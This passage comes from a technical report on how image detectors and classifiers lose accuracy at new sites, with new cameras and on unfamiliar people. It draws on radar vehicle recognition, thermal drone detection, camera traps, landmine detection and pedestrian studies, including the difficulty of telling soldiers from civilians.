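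The high scores in the first two columns should also be read with some caution. The standard ATRNet-STAR split is random, and Shaya warns that images of one vehicle taken from neighbouring directions are near-duplicates. Some of the 63.3% may therefore come from leakage, with the network recognising the same patch of ground it saw in training. The 96.8% was measured on validation data and is probably too high as well. Neither problem affects the 22.8% or the 30.8%, because no image from the test scenes was in the training data.

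Shaya tested whether a network that has seen many radar images pays more attention to the vehicle, using SARATR-X, a foundation model, meaning a large general-purpose network that developers adapt to particular tasks. Its developers had trained it on about 180,000 radar images by hiding parts of each one and having the network fill them in. On whole images it matched ConvNeXt, with 99.1% on MSTAR and 91.3% on the random split of ATRNet-STAR. On the background alone it scored 79.2% against ConvNeXt's 73.3% on MSTAR, and 67.5% against 63.3% on ATRNet-STAR. In the new scenes it scored 16.8% on whole images and 26.1% on the vehicle alone.

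Shaya concludes that SARATR-X relies on the background more than ConvNeXt does. The background-only scores show that SARATR-X is better at extracting information from clutter, but they don't quite establish greater reliance on it, because they come from networks that had only the background to learn from. SARATR-X may have learned what terrain looks like by filling in hidden terrain, though Shaya has not tested this explanation. The new scenes give more direct evidence of reliance, and the two networks differ little on them. Hiding the surroundings raised SARATR-X's score by 9.3 points and ConvNeXt's by 8.0. It is also unclear which network performs better on new scenes, because their ranking is reversed in the official benchmark. But both results are evidence against the idea that more radar pretraining solves the problem by itself.

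### Viewing angle

A network can also respond to the radar's downward viewing angle. ATRNet-STAR has images taken at 15°, 30°, 45° and 60° below the horizontal. Shaya trained networks on every combination of one, two or three of these angles, always with a total of 230 images of each vehicle type, and tested them at the angles left out.

Accuracy depended mainly on the gap between the test angle and the nearest training angle. It averaged 57% at a gap of 15°, 39% at 30° and 26% at 45°. Networks trained at a single angle scored between 83% and 89% on held-back images from that angle. Spreading the same number of images over more angles did not help. A network trained only at 30° scored 71.0% at 45°, while one trained at both 15° and 30° scored 63.9%, because half its images came from 15°, the less useful angle. The result might be different with more images at every angle.

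Another experiment copied a common situation in which a developer has complete images of most vehicles but not all. Shaya trained networks on images taken at 15° and 60°, but withheld the 60° images of ten of the 40 vehicle types. Accuracy on those ten types at 60° was 9.0%, compared with 22.4% when no type had 60° training images. The networks misidentified 89.5% of the images of the ten types as one of the other 30. They had apparently learned to associate a steep view with the vehicles they had seen from a steep angle in training.

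This matters for the user because the software would seem to work reasonably well at that angle, with 68.6% accuracy on the other 30 types. If an army has images of its own vehicles from every angle but images of an opponent's from only one, the software could tend to mislabel the opponent's vehicles as the army's own when they are seen from a new angle. Because the radar's angle is always known, Shaya suggests passing the image to a human analyst when that angle is far from the nearest training image's.

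### From cropped radar images to detectors

A buyer can't assume these percentages apply to a person detector that uses an ordinary camera. Radar images look very different from photographs, so a buyer would need separate tests to measure how much a camera-based detector loses at a new site. ATRNet-STAR also has only three test scenes, one of them with just 11 vehicle types. The 0.8-point spread that Shaya reports around the 22.8% covers only three training runs of the same network, not other factories or towns.

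The task also differs, because every cropped image contains a vehicle and the classifier only has to decide which type it is. Anything that differs between the types can help it. A detector also has to find the object. Its training images usually contain plenty of empty ground around the people, and training penalises it for false alarms there. Background cues are therefore probably less of a danger when a detector decides whether an object is present than when it decides what the object is. A detector that has to tell a military truck from a civilian one could still rely on the road or mud around it.

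To adapt masking to detectors, the company could replace the person in each of the 10,000 airfield frames with grass copied from nearby and run the same detector again. Any box that remains where the person stood must come from something else, such as a shadow, a path or a trace of the editing. To control for the editing, the company could make the same kind of replacement on empty ground. It could also blur or replace the surroundings and leave the person untouched, but a fall in recall could mean either that the detector relied on the background or that the altered images differ too much from its training images.

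A good result in such a test would rule out one cause of failure but would not establish the detector's recall in a town. Shaya's vehicle-only network had far less background to rely on than the whole-image network, yet it still fell from 94.7% to 30.8% in new scenes.

### When background cues are useful

Relying on a background cue is a fault only if the cue stops working in service. A detector on fixed perimeter cameras may perform better if it uses the fence and the runway to judge the size of a distant figure.

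Some cues outside the vehicle are also caused by it. The shape of its radar shadow, for example, reflects its height and outline. Belloni and colleagues' network recognised the D7 bulldozer 80% of the time from its shadow alone. Training a network to ignore shadows would make little sense, although they change with the viewing angle and the ground.

Doctors sometimes mark suspicious skin with purple ink. In 2019, Winkler and colleagues found that a commercial program rated the same skin as more likely to be cancerous when it was marked. *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*, an essay on cues of this kind, argues that this may not be an error, because a doctor's concern is real evidence and the ink records it. Relying on the ink would become a problem if hospitals differed in how they used it.

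In security work, unlike most of medicine, the people in the picture may be trying to avoid detection. If nearly everyone in the training images walks on a path, a detector may learn to use the path as a cue for people, and its average recall may rise. An intruder is more likely to crawl through the long grass, so the same cue can make the detector miss the people the buyer wanted it to find. A test in which volunteers behave normally would not reveal this problem.

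### The story of the tanks and the weather

Discussions of background cues often include a story about a neural network trained to spot tanks hidden among trees. In the usual version, the US Army's network classifies every test photograph correctly, then fails completely on new ones. Someone notices that all the photographs with tanks were taken on cloudy days and all those without tanks on sunny days, so the network has learned to distinguish the weather rather than detect tanks.

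There is no good evidence that the tank experiment took place. *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* collects dozens of versions, which disagree about the decade, the country, whether the tanks were American or Soviet, and whether the network relied on the clouds, the time of day or how the film was developed. None leads back to a report of the experiment. Fraser (1998), whose web version contrasts cloudy and sunny days, admits that the story "might be apocryphal".

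The earliest printed version of the story identified in the essay is from 1992, by the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus and Stuart Dreyfus, who called it a "legend". A BBC television series had included a similar account the year before. As Jeff Kaufman observed in *Detecting Tanks*, Hubert Dreyfus told the story again in a 1992 book in nearly the same words, but without the word "legend". Neither of the Dreyfus texts gives a source.

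The story may have grown from a remark at a conference. In 2013, the computer scientist Edward Fredkin recalled hearing a talk in Los Angeles about half a century earlier on a network that detected tanks. He said he had suggested from the audience that the network had only learned to tell bright pictures from dim ones. He did not report that anyone had confirmed this.

Researchers did work on finding tanks at the time. *Recognition system design by statistical analysis* (Kanal and Randall, 1964) described work that included tanks in aerial photographs, and a declassified report, *Analysis of Prenormalization Techniques for Imagery Screening*, lists "Tanks-Versus-Background Experiments". But Kanal remembered the project as a success, and the Army took it seriously enough to classify the final reports. According to the essay, the researchers also processed their images in a way that removed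 differences in overall brightness, so their system may not have been able to make the mistake in the story.

The popular example of a network that told wolves from huskies by the snow in the picture also needs a correction. Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained the network badly in 2016 to see whether people would notice.

The essay also argues that such failures are rarer than the story suggests, partly because developers now start from networks pretrained on huge and varied collections of photographs. That may be true of overall brightness, but the argument is weaker for backgrounds in general, because Shaya's ConvNeXt was pretrained this way and still reached 73.3% on MSTAR with the vehicles removed. MSTAR is also a military example, and it is better documented than the tank story.

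The closest real parallel is an insect classifier. Thomas Dietterich, a computer scientist, had students photograph specimens of 54 kinds of insect in alcohol, one box at a time, with a single kind in each box. Bubbles formed in the alcohol in different patterns on different days, and the classifier learned to tell the insects apart by the bubbles. Dietterich discovered this from a map of the pixels that had influenced the classifier's answers, and concluded that researchers should always randomise the order of the photographs, even when they don't know what might go wrong. At an airfield, that would mean alternating between empty scenes and scenes with people throughout the day, instead of filming the volunteers in the morning and the empty runway after lunch.

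## Tests on new places and new cameras

Testers have to run a detector on images from other places and other cameras to measure how much accuracy it loses when either changes. Masking experiments can't measure this loss. Few testers can afford to film at a dozen sites, but they can use collections that other groups have already recorded and labelled.

### How to read a transfer table

In a cross-dataset test, researchers train a separate detector on each of several image collections, then test every detector on all of the collections. Lenhard and colleagues did this with thermal images of drones. They used the same YOLO model each time, so only the training images differed. The images came from three public collections:

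- CST has 220 recordings from ground platforms and drones. They cover cities and countryside, day and night, and different seasons.
- Hamburg2 has 23 recordings of flights at a harbour and on a university campus. Two thermal cameras, a FLIR and an InfraTec, filmed the same flights.
- LRDDv3 has 38 recordings in which one drone films others in the air. Its images use false colours instead of shades of grey.

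Lenhard and colleagues used Hamburg2 both as a whole and one camera at a time, which gives five rows and five columns. The figures are mAP at an IoU threshold of 0.25.

| Trained on | Tested on CST | Hamburg2 (both) | Hamburg2 FLIR | Hamburg2 InfraTec | LRDDv3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CST | 0.747 | 0.732 | 0.751 | 0.543 | 0.010 |
| Hamburg2 (both) | 0.291 | 0.685 | 0.692 | 0.619 | 0.002 |
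| Hamburg2 FLIR | 0.277 | 0.609 | 0.625 | 0.459 | 0.001 |
| Hamburg2 InfraTec | 0.131 | 0.622 | 0.614 | 0.690 | 0.095 |
| LRDDv3 | 0.426 | 0.746 | 0.764 | 0.619 | 0.418 |

All the detectors in a column were tested on the same images, so the differences between their scores come from training. Along a row, the detector stays the same but the images change, and a low score may only mean that the images are difficult. The LRDDv3 detector, for example, scored 0.418 on its own collection and 0.764 on the FLIR images because the LRDDv3 test is harder, not because the detector works better on unfamiliar images. A fairer way to measure the loss on a new collection is to compare the detector's score with that of the detector trained on that collection, in the same column. On the CST images, the Hamburg2 detector scored 0.291 and the CST detector 0.747.

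Even those baseline scores differ in whether they already include a change of place. The Hamburg2 baseline does, because that campus is the held-out site mentioned earlier. CST and LRDDv3 separate only the recordings, so the same place may appear in both training and testing.

The loss also depends on which collection is used for training and which for testing. The detector trained on CST did well on Hamburg2 (0.732), but the one trained on Hamburg2 did badly on CST, so a single number can't describe the gap between two collections. The choice of training images also mattered much more than the choice of model. Seven YOLO models trained on CST scored between 0.648 and 0.759 on its test images, while one model trained separately on each of the five sources scored between 0.131 and 0.747.

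At a confidence threshold of 0.25, the CST detector missed 93% of the drones in the InfraTec images, although its mAP there was 0.543. Average precision can't exceed the best recall a detector reaches at any threshold, so the detector must have drawn boxes around roughly half of the drones or more, but scored most of those boxes below 0.25. A lower threshold would recover many of these drones, but a tester would need labelled images from the new camera to choose it. An operator might not notice the problem, because only 10% of the reported detections were wrong.

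### Two cameras filming the same flights

The comparison between the two Hamburg2 cameras comes closest to isolating the effect of changing the camera. On the InfraTec images, the detector trained on FLIR images scored 0.459, against 0.690 for the one trained on InfraTec images. On the FLIR images, the detector trained on InfraTec images did almost as well as the one trained on FLIR images, scoring 0.614 against 0.625.

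Both detectors were trained on the same flights at the same harbour, and in each comparison they were tested on the same images, so a change of place or drone can't explain the loss of 0.231. Much of the loss probably comes from differences in sensor, lens, resolution and image processing. But the cameras also had different viewpoints and fields of view, so a drone could appear larger in one camera's images than in the other's, or against a different part of the scene. The InfraTec test also has only 2,446 frames from a handful of flights, which makes the exact size of the loss uncertain.

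The results don't show why the loss was so much greater in one direction. A buyer who installs a new camera at an old site can lose a third of the mAP.

Many thermal cameras also print the time, a cross-hair or a temperature scale over the image. Lenhard and colleagues found that characters in these overlays sometimes triggered false detections, and that a character overlapping a drone pulled the detector's box towards it. They warn that a detector may learn to rely on overlays that the camera used in service may not produce.

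### When a detector trained elsewhere does better

Training on images from the intended camera does not always give the best detector. On the FLIR images, the detectors trained on CST and LRDDv3 scored 0.751 and 0.764, while the detector trained on FLIR images scored 0.625. The CST and LRDDv3 detectors also led at an IoU threshold of 0.5. The FLIR detector led only when Lenhard and colleagues averaged the scores over thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95, which gives more credit for precise boxes. It then scored 0.447, against 0.431 for CST and 0.371 for LRDDv3.

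Part of that reversal comes from labelling habits. Some annotators draw the box tightly around a drone's body, while others include the arms and spinning propellers. The boxes in LRDDv3 are fairly loose, so a detector trained on them loses points on test sets with tighter boxes. Exact boxes matter mainly if the software has to aim something at the drone.

The "local" detector was trained on images from the same camera as the test images, but from a different site. CST and LRDDv3 were recorded with other cameras and contain a greater variety of scenes. The amount of training data can't be the whole explanation, because LRDDv3 has fewer training frames (18,460) than the FLIR set (26,368). The variety of scenes may have made up for the unfamiliar camera, though it did not on the InfraTec images, where the InfraTec detector remained the best.

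### Difficult backgrounds and unfamiliar ones

A detector can do badly in a town because its training images included few towns, or because drones are hard to see there. More training images from towns should help in the first case but may do little in the second. Lenhard and colleagues sorted the CST recordings by background, so we can compare the miss rate for each background with that background's share of the training frames.

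| Background | Share of training frames | Miss rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Water | 9% | 12% |
| Sky | 7% | 22% |
| Mountains | 16% | 51% |
| Jungle | 4% | 58% |
| Buildings | 43% | 64% |
| Urban areas | 21% | 68% |

All seven YOLO models missed between 56% and 76% of drones in urban areas, but only between 9% and 13% over water. The two backgrounds with the highest miss rates made up almost two thirds of the training frames, so a lack of examples can't explain the misses.

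One physical cause of missed detections is thermal crossover, which happens when a drone is about as warm as its background and almost disappears from the thermal image. The miss rate was 65% for drones with thermal crossover and 38% for the others. In the building scenes, the drones that every model missed were mostly in front of the façade. A different kind of sensor might help more there than further training.

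The miss rates come from only 60 test recordings, an average of ten per background, and the recordings differ in drone, distance and weather. The background labels are also coarse. The mountain recordings show some drones against the sky and others in front of forested slopes, and the detector found those against the sky more reliably.

### Two military sites and two viewpoints

The military frames that Liezenga and colleagues used come from STORE, a collection from a European Defence Fund project. Only project members can access the images, so no public model can have been trained on them. The test covered eight model families, six from the YOLO series and two from a newer design called DETR. The best detector, a version of RT-DETR, had the AP of 29% mentioned earlier.

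All 13 videos from Fontevraud in France show the scene from the air, and all 67 from near Kongsberg in Norway show it from the ground. The best detector had these APs at an IoU threshold of 0.5:

| Site | From the air | From the ground |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fontevraud | 18.7% | no images |
| Kongsberg | no images | 29.7% |

The detector did 11 points better at Kongsberg. This could be because the ground-level view is easier, because the site is easier, or because of some combination of the two. Let v be the gain from changing the air view to the ground view, and p the gain from moving from France to Norway. If the two effects simply add up, the table shows only that

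v + p = 11 points

The viewpoint could account for the whole difference (v = 11, p = 0), and so could the place (v = 0, p = 11). v could even be 25 and p −14, which would mean that the snowy Norwegian site is much harder and the easier view hides this. Statisticians call two factors confounded when they change together like this. A thousand more videos of the same two kinds would make the estimate of 11 more precise but would not separate v from p.

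Only images for one of the empty cells could do that. If the project flew a drone at Kongsberg, it could compare two sites from the same viewpoint and obtain p directly. With both cells filled, it could also check whether the effects are additive. Liezenga and colleagues acknowledge the flaw and say that a mix of viewpoints at both sites would have been better.

They also trained the detectors further on VisDrone, a collection of civilian drone images from Chinese cities and suburbs. For the best detector, this raised the AP on the French air images from 18.7% to 25.8% and lowered it on the Norwegian ground images from 29.7% to 21.9%. All eight families showed the same pattern. The VisDrone images have the same viewpoint as the French ones but were taken elsewhere, so the viewpoint, or the small objects that come with it, was probably part of the difficulty in France. The experiment doesn't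 give a value for v, though, because city scenes may have made the detectors worse in snowy countryside for reasons unrelated to the viewpoint.

Liezenga and colleagues conclude that training on military images remains crucial. That is plausible, but their experiment didn't test it, because they trained no detector on STORE and so had no baseline for comparison. A detector trained on similar military images might have reached 40% or 90% on the same test, and only a score of 90% would mean that the civilian training was the main problem.

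This kind of confounding also occurs outside military work. In *SatoyamaCT*, Inoshita, Hisayama and colleagues (2026) collected 12,642 animal images from three regions of Japan, using photographs in one region and video in the other two. They point out that this confounds region with format. Comparing the two video regions would at least keep the format the same.

### Wildlife cameras

Camera traps stay in one spot and take pictures when heat or movement triggers them. Each camera's background hardly changes between pictures, which makes camera traps useful for studying changes of place. In *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018) chose 20 camera locations in the American Southwest, so that the region and its animals stayed the same. They trained networks on pictures taken on even-numbered days at ten of the locations. They tested them on pictures taken on odd-numbered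 days at those ten locations and on pictures from nine new ones, keeping the last location for validation.

| Task | Measure | Training locations | New locations |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Naming the animal, whole picture | error | 19% | 41% |
| Naming the animal, cropped picture | error | 8% | 20% |
| Finding the animal, single pictures | mAP | 77–78% | 70–71% |
| Finding the animal, most confident picture of each sequence | mAP | 85–86% | 84–85% |

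Cropping the pictures to the animal removed most of the background and halved the error rate, but the rate still more than doubled at new locations. Performance fell much less for finding animals than for identifying them, as expected from the earlier argument about background cues.

The last row is encouraging for security cameras, because a guard needs only one good detection per intruder. Each trigger produced up to five pictures about a second apart, and when Beery and colleagues scored only the most confident detection in each sequence, the loss at new locations almost disappeared. But the detectors were still far from ready for such work, since at 95% recall their precision was only 1%, or 99 false detections for every correct one.

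More training pictures from the same places barely improved accuracy at new ones. The network correctly identified 80.6% of animals at new locations when trained on a quarter of the cropped pictures from each training location, 83.0% with half, and 83.4% with all of them. Extra recordings at one airfield could likewise add little as training data.

The design doesn't fully isolate the effect of location, because some locations had different camera models, with infrared light at some and a white flash at others. Beery and colleagues also deliberately kept the seasons out of the comparison by alternating days.

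Later work has confirmed that the loss is common, but its size varies widely. Alsini (2026), in *Eyes in the Wild and Minds in the Loop*, reviewed 201 studies of AI for camera traps published since 2020. Where studies measured the loss outside the training data, it ranged from six points to nearly seventy, though they used different measures. Only 62% of the studies ran such a test, a share that has not grown since 2020. *Democratising Camera Trap AI* (2026), a paper on a detector for British mammals, reports strong results on held-back pictures from the same pool as the training data, but warns that they don't show how the detector would perform at a new site, with a new camera or in a new season.

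*From Hosted Service to Field-Owned Infrastructure* (2026) describes a stricter test. It uses three African collections that contributed nothing to the training data, and excludes two others because they did contribute. It calculates margins of error by resampling whole camera sites, wherever sites are identified in the data, just as a tester would resample whole recordings.

Alsini also notes reports that classifiers trained on many varied sites transfer acceptably. In a 2021 example, *Automated location invariant animal detection in camera trap images* compared detectors trained on varied public photographs with detectors trained on other camera traps, testing both on pictures from the Serengeti. Those trained on public photographs reached mAPs of 82% to 89%, compared with 39% to 67% for those trained on camera traps. For warthogs, the scores were 89% and 54%, even though the camera-trap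 detector had learned from the same subspecies. As with the thermal drone images, variety seems to have mattered more than using the same kind of camera.

When software is unreliable at a new place, it can pass doubtful cases to a person. In the Japanese region where Inoshita and colleagues' classifier did worst, it was 59% accurate overall but 82% accurate on the half of the images it was most confident about. This approach helps less with a detector, because nobody will check an object it never marked.

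### Landmines in a separate set of images

A study at Binghamton University in New York shows how far a score can fall without a move to another country. Karwandyar, Pingel and Nikulin (2026), in *Deep Learning and Multiview-Based Detection of Scatterable PFM-1 Landmines*, trained YOLO detectors to find a plastic mine about 12 cm wide that aircraft and artillery scatter over large areas. One detector learned only from pictures of the mine, and the other also learned from COCO, a large public collection of everyday objects. The researchers tested both on pictures from the original collection and then on a completely separate one. Rock-Torcivia (2026), in *AI landmine detection reveals bigger problems in computer vision testing*, gives the results:

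| Training pictures | Test pictures | Recall | Precision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mines only | original collection | 93% | 57% |
| Mines only | separate collection | 24% | 74% |
| Mines and everyday objects | original collection | 85% | 94% |
| Mines and everyday objects | separate collection | 14% | 80% |

For every 100 mines in the original collection, the first detector found 93 and raised about 70 false alarms. In the separate collection, it found 24 and raised about eight false alarms. Its precision rose because it reported so few objects, so a buyer who looked only at precision would think the detector had improved. The CST drone detector behaved similarly on the InfraTec images, where it missed almost everything but was usually right when it reported a drone.

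Several things changed at once here too. According to *detecting plastic butterfly landmines from the air*, a summary of the paper by the security firm Red Sky Alliance, the separate pictures came from new locations and sensors and included 3D-printed replicas as well as the real, inert mine. The replicas probably didn't cause the drop, since the detectors found them at least as easily as the real mine. The original collection also had more than 5,800 pictures of a single mine, so leakage may have inflated the first set of scores.

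Whether a recall of 24% is useful depends on the job. Binghamton University (2026) quotes Karwandyar describing the method as a first pass to decide whether an area is potentially hazardous. If an area contained 20 mines and the detector had an independent 24% chance of finding each, the probability of finding at least one would be 1 − 0.76²⁰, or more than 99%. In practice, the misses would not be independent, because all 20 mines might lie in the same long grass. The detector could still help to mark a suspect field, but its recall is far too low to declare a path safe.

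### Object size and labels

A detector may do worse at a new site because the objects are smaller in the image, as well as because the background is different. On CST, the main YOLO model missed 71% of drones with boxes smaller than 64 square pixels, and 34% of those between 256 and 1,024. If 20% of the drones at one site were in the smaller group and 80% in the larger, the miss rate would be 0.2 × 71% + 0.8 × 34%, or about 41%. At a second site with the proportions reversed, it would be about 64%. The difference would come entirely from size, perhaps because the second site has a wider lens or its drones fly further away. The contrast is even greater for RT-DETR on the STORE images, where AP, averaged over IoU thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95, is 55% for large objects and 8% for small ones.

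Differences in labelling can lower a detector's score on a new collection in ways that nobody would notice in service. Besides drawing boxes differently, collections use different names for the same object, so a detector may find a vehicle and still get no credit for it. In *Towards Robust Cross-Dataset Object Detection Generalization under Domain Specificity*, Chakraborty, Mitra and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of names using four collections of everyday and driving scenes. They first scored only the labels that two collections shared, then counted each predicted label as the closest one in meaning. This raised every cross-dataset mAP, but only by 0.01 to 0.04, and many scores remained very low. Different names therefore explained only a small part of the loss. The boxes were left unchanged, so the experiment doesn't show how much different rules for drawing them contributed.

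Some losses are specific to one collection rather than to a kind of place or camera. Silva, Remer and colleagues (2026) tested for this in *A Benchmark for Vehicle Attribute Classification in Cross-Domain Surveillance Scenarios*, using seven Brazilian collections of vehicle images, three from fixed traffic cameras and four from more varied settings. In one experiment, they trained classifiers on some collections of both kinds and tested them on other collections of both kinds. The scores were lower than when they mixed images from all seven collections in training and testing. The general type of camera setting can't explain the difference, because both types appeared in both training and testing. The classifiers had probably learned details of particular collections, such as their lighting or image quality.

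These results rule out a standard correction for converting the airfield detector's 96% recall into a figure for a town, because some detectors lost almost nothing on unfamiliar images, others failed almost completely, and a few did better than the locally trained one. The company would have to measure recall in the town. To learn why recall had changed, it would also need to keep the camera, distances, volunteers and labelling rules the same. Any remaining difference would then come from the place, including its light, temperature and weather as well as the background.

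## Clothing, posture and behaviour of the people in the test

People in the new region will dress and move differently from the volunteers in the airfield test, and some will be children, or will be injured or hiding. The detector's recall could therefore be different for them even if they were tested at the same airfield.

### What clothing changes in an image

An ordinary camera records the light that clothes reflect, so a green uniform has little contrast against grass and a lot against a white wall. Camouflage lowers the contrast and breaks up the outline, because its patches don't follow the shape of the body. A long robe or a poncho hides the gaps between the legs and between the arms and the trunk. A network can learn to recognise the texture of stripes, folds and pockets at close range, but this texture blurs away at a distance.

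A thermal camera records heat from the outermost surface. A thick coat keeps body heat in, so on a cold day its outside is closer to the air temperature than the outside of a thin shirt. The wearer may appear as a bright face above a dim body, which is a problem if the training images were taken in summer and show the whole figure as bright.

Hats, helmets and headscarves change the outline of the head and shoulders, and a heavy load changes the outline of the whole body. *Deteção de alvos terrestres a partir de um UAV* (Pinto, 2022), a Portuguese Naval School thesis on finding soldiers from a drone, tested a ready-made YOLO detector on video of marines training in Lithuania. The detector labelled some of the marines as horses, probably because of the equipment they were carrying. Pinto later trained a detector on military images, but left out ten minutes of footage of soldiers with large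 packs because there were few similar images. The new detector therefore had little chance to learn what a heavily loaded soldier looks like.

Detectors can have trouble with clothing that people notice easily. In the airfield example, recall is lower for high-visibility vests (92%) than for green uniforms (97%). The training images may have contained few vests, or the people in vests may have been working among vehicles that partly hid them. The gap could also be due to chance. If each recording shows one outfit, only eight of the 40 recordings show vests. With a correlation of 0.5 between frames, the 2,000 frames from those eight recordings provide about as much information as 16 independent frames, and the margin of error on the 92% is about 13 percentage points.

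### When the mix of people changes

The table below shows 1,000 appearances in the region where the buyer wants to use the detector, assuming that 30% of the people wear the green uniform, 10% wear vests and 60% wear clothes that the test didn't include. The 60% recall for unfamiliar clothes is also an assumption.

| Clothing | Appearances | Recall | Found | Missed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
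| Green uniform | 300 | 97% | 291 | 9 |
| High-visibility vest | 100 | 92% | 92 | 8 |
| Unfamiliar clothes | 600 | 60% | 360 | 240 |
| All | 1,000 | 74% | 743 | 257 |

Overall recall falls from 96% to about 74% without any change in the software. Of the 257 misses, 240 (93%) are people in unfamiliar clothes.

Overall recall depends heavily on the recall assumed for unfamiliar clothes. If that figure is r, overall recall is 38.3% + 0.6r, which comes to 92% if r is 90% and 56% if r is 30%. Without any assumption about r, the buyer knows only that overall recall would lie between 38% and 98%. Even this range assumes that uniforms and vests are as easy to find in the new region as on the airfield.

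### Posture, hidden limbs and age

Most of the measurements come from research on self-driving cars. Khoshkdahan, Akbari and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Overall Accuracy*, tested eight detectors on 194,909 pedestrians in street scenes from 31 European cities. People had marked 17 points on each body, such as the knees and wrists, and noted whether each point was visible. The researchers used these points to sort the pedestrians by posture and compared miss rates. At a confidence threshold of 0.25, the detectors missed 22% of pedestrians on average.

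| Group with more misses | Compared with | Difference in miss rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Legs straight and close together | legs apart or a knee bent | 6.8 points |
| Neither elbow sharply bent | at least one sharply bent | 4.9 points |
| Seen from the side | seen from the front | 3.0 points |
| Seen from the side | seen from behind | 6.3 points |
| A hip, knee or ankle hidden | the same joint visible | 21.1 points |
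| A shoulder, elbow or wrist hidden | the same joint visible | 12.2 points |
| An eye or ear, or the nose, hidden | the same part visible | 4.7 points |

A person standing still with arms down is harder to find than one who is walking or holding a phone. Rarity doesn't seem to explain the difference, at least for the arms, because pedestrians without a sharply bent elbow were three times as common in these scenes as those with one. Legs that are apart may make a more distinctive shape.

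The 21 points don't measure the effect of losing sight of one knee, because someone standing behind a parked car has hidden hips, knees and ankles all at once. Hiding the eyes and nose probably mattered so little because they are hidden whenever a person faces away from the camera, with the rest of the body in full view.

The difference between the two leg positions was smaller for better detectors. At a threshold of 0.5, it was 14.8 points for a large general-purpose YOLO model and 2.1 for Cascade R-CNN, a detector trained specifically on pedestrians. For the same YOLO model, the difference grew with the threshold, from 4.6 points when every box counted to 15.7 at 0.75. A buyer who raises the threshold to reduce false alarms may therefore miss more of the people who are standing still.

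The pedestrians were all at least 60 pixels tall, so the study provides little evidence about distant figures. When Khoshkdahan and colleagues repeated the comparisons on people taller than 110 pixels, all the differences were in the same direction as before.

A person's age can affect detection more than their posture does. *Bias Behind the Wheel* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested eight pedestrian detectors on four collections of street images. Two people labelled each pedestrian as a child or an adult and as male or female, and the study used existing skin-tone labels for the one collection that had them. The miss rate was 20 percentage points higher for children than for adults. The gaps were much smaller for gender (1.2 points) and skin tone (0.4 points), although the detectors missed noticeably more women than men at night.

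Those averages cover only people who are at least 50 pixels tall and mostly unobstructed, and the skin-tone figure is based on only 3,513 labels from US images. The averages therefore don't rule out an effect of skin tone, and Khoshkdahan and colleagues cite earlier work that found lower precision for people with darker skin in poor light.

In *Age and gender bias in pedestrian detection algorithms*, Brandao (2019) found that all 24 of the best methods then available missed children more often than adults. Brandao suggested that this could be because children are smaller, appear less often in the training images, and run, play and bend down more than adults do. More training images of children might help with unfamiliar movements, but detecting a small figure may require a camera with higher resolution.

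### How close the evidence comes to clothing

None of these three studies compared people by their clothes. Clothing may have affected some of the results, since a long coat hides the knees and men and women often dress differently. The researchers didn't separate the effect of clothing from that of the other differences.

For *NOMAD*, Russell Bernal, Scheirer and Cleland-Huang (2023) filmed 100 adult volunteers from a drone at 12 places, including farms, a quarry and a lake shore. Each person walked, lay down and hid behind an obstacle, and repeated the routine with the drone at five distances from 10 to 90 metres. Annotators rated how much of the body was visible in each of 42,825 frames on a ten-step scale. Three detectors trained mainly on ground-level photographs did much worse as less of the body showed, even at 10 metres, and worse again at longer distances.

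The collection also includes a description of each volunteer's outfit, so a researcher could calculate recall by clothing colour. But each volunteer had a particular obstacle at a particular place, and the filming ran from summer to winter. If recall were low for people in brown jackets, the cause could be the jackets or the autumn woods behind them.

*HitoMi-Cam* (Ono, 2025) describes a camera that detects people by their clothing rather than their body shape. It measures each pixel's brightness in four narrow colour bands, one of them just beyond ordinary red, and classifies the pixel as fabric or not. Ono compared it with standard detectors in three kinds of scene. The figures are AP at an IoU threshold of 0.2.

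| Detector | People in ordinary scenes | One person on a swing | Clothes on the ground |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| YOLOv5n (smallest) | 86% | 76% | 51% |
| YOLOv5x (largest) | 98% | 98% | 54% |
| HitoMi-Cam | 34% | 96% | 94% |

The swing put the body into unusual postures, which lowered the small YOLO model's score by ten points but did not change the largest model's score. This result is encouraging for posture, but it comes from 300 frames of one person.

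For the last column, Ono simulated a search for disaster victims using clothes with nobody in them. A YOLO detector that ignores an empty jacket is arguably correct, so the 54% doesn't show how often it would miss an injured person.

Ono also photographed 84 garments outdoors in clear weather, and HitoMi-Cam recognised 71 of them. It missed the other 13 even though its training data included measurements of all 84. This comes closest to a test of clothing alone, but HitoMi-Cam identifies materials, so an ordinary detector might have no trouble with those 13 garments and fail on others.

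To isolate the effect of clothing, testers would have to film the same people walking the same route in different clothes, at about the same time of day. None of the studies described here ran that test with an ordinary detector, and none compared camouflage with other dress. They show that a person's posture, visibility and age can change recall by a few points to more than 20, but they give no figure for clothing. The 60% in the airfield calculation is therefore an assumption until the company measures it.

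### Telling soldiers from civilians

Finding a person and deciding whether that person is a soldier are separate tasks. A person detector can do well by learning the shape of the head, shoulders and limbs, whatever the person is wearing. Soldiers and civilians share that shape, so the software has to tell them apart by uniform, helmet, weapon or behaviour. From a distance, the colour of the clothes may be the only visible cue.

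Clothes are also an unreliable way to tell civilians from fighters, which armed forces have a legal duty to do. Hunters wear camouflage jackets, and some fighters wear jeans. Even a detector that recognised every uniform perfectly would misclassify these people.

Pinto first trained a small YOLO model on 3,436 images in which the only label was "soldier". On 52 images containing 85 civilians, it produced 57 false soldier detections at a confidence threshold of 0.3 and still produced 13 at 0.8. This was predictable, because training with one label had not required the model to distinguish soldiers from other people.

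Pinto then trained a second model on 447 internet pictures of soldiers and civilians. It reached an mAP of 96% on images held back from the same set, but had difficulty telling the two groups apart in new drone video. A third model, trained on both sets of images, had a lower mAP of 84% but did better in the video. It still either missed a civilian lying on the ground or labelled the civilian as a soldier, and it missed soldiers in white uniforms. The two test videos last 69 seconds in total and show at most four people, which is too little to estimate how often these errors occur.

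In the third model's training images, the aerial views came from military exercises, while the civilians came from internet pictures not taken from drones. The model could therefore have learned to associate a view from above with soldiers. Pinto didn't test for this, but it would fit the mistake with the civilian on the ground.

Overall scores can hide poor results for civilians when soldiers make up most of the data. On the held-back images, the third model made 2,162 correct detections, of which only 43 were of civilians. Its recall over both groups was 83%, and would have fallen only to 81% if it had missed all of those 43 civilians.

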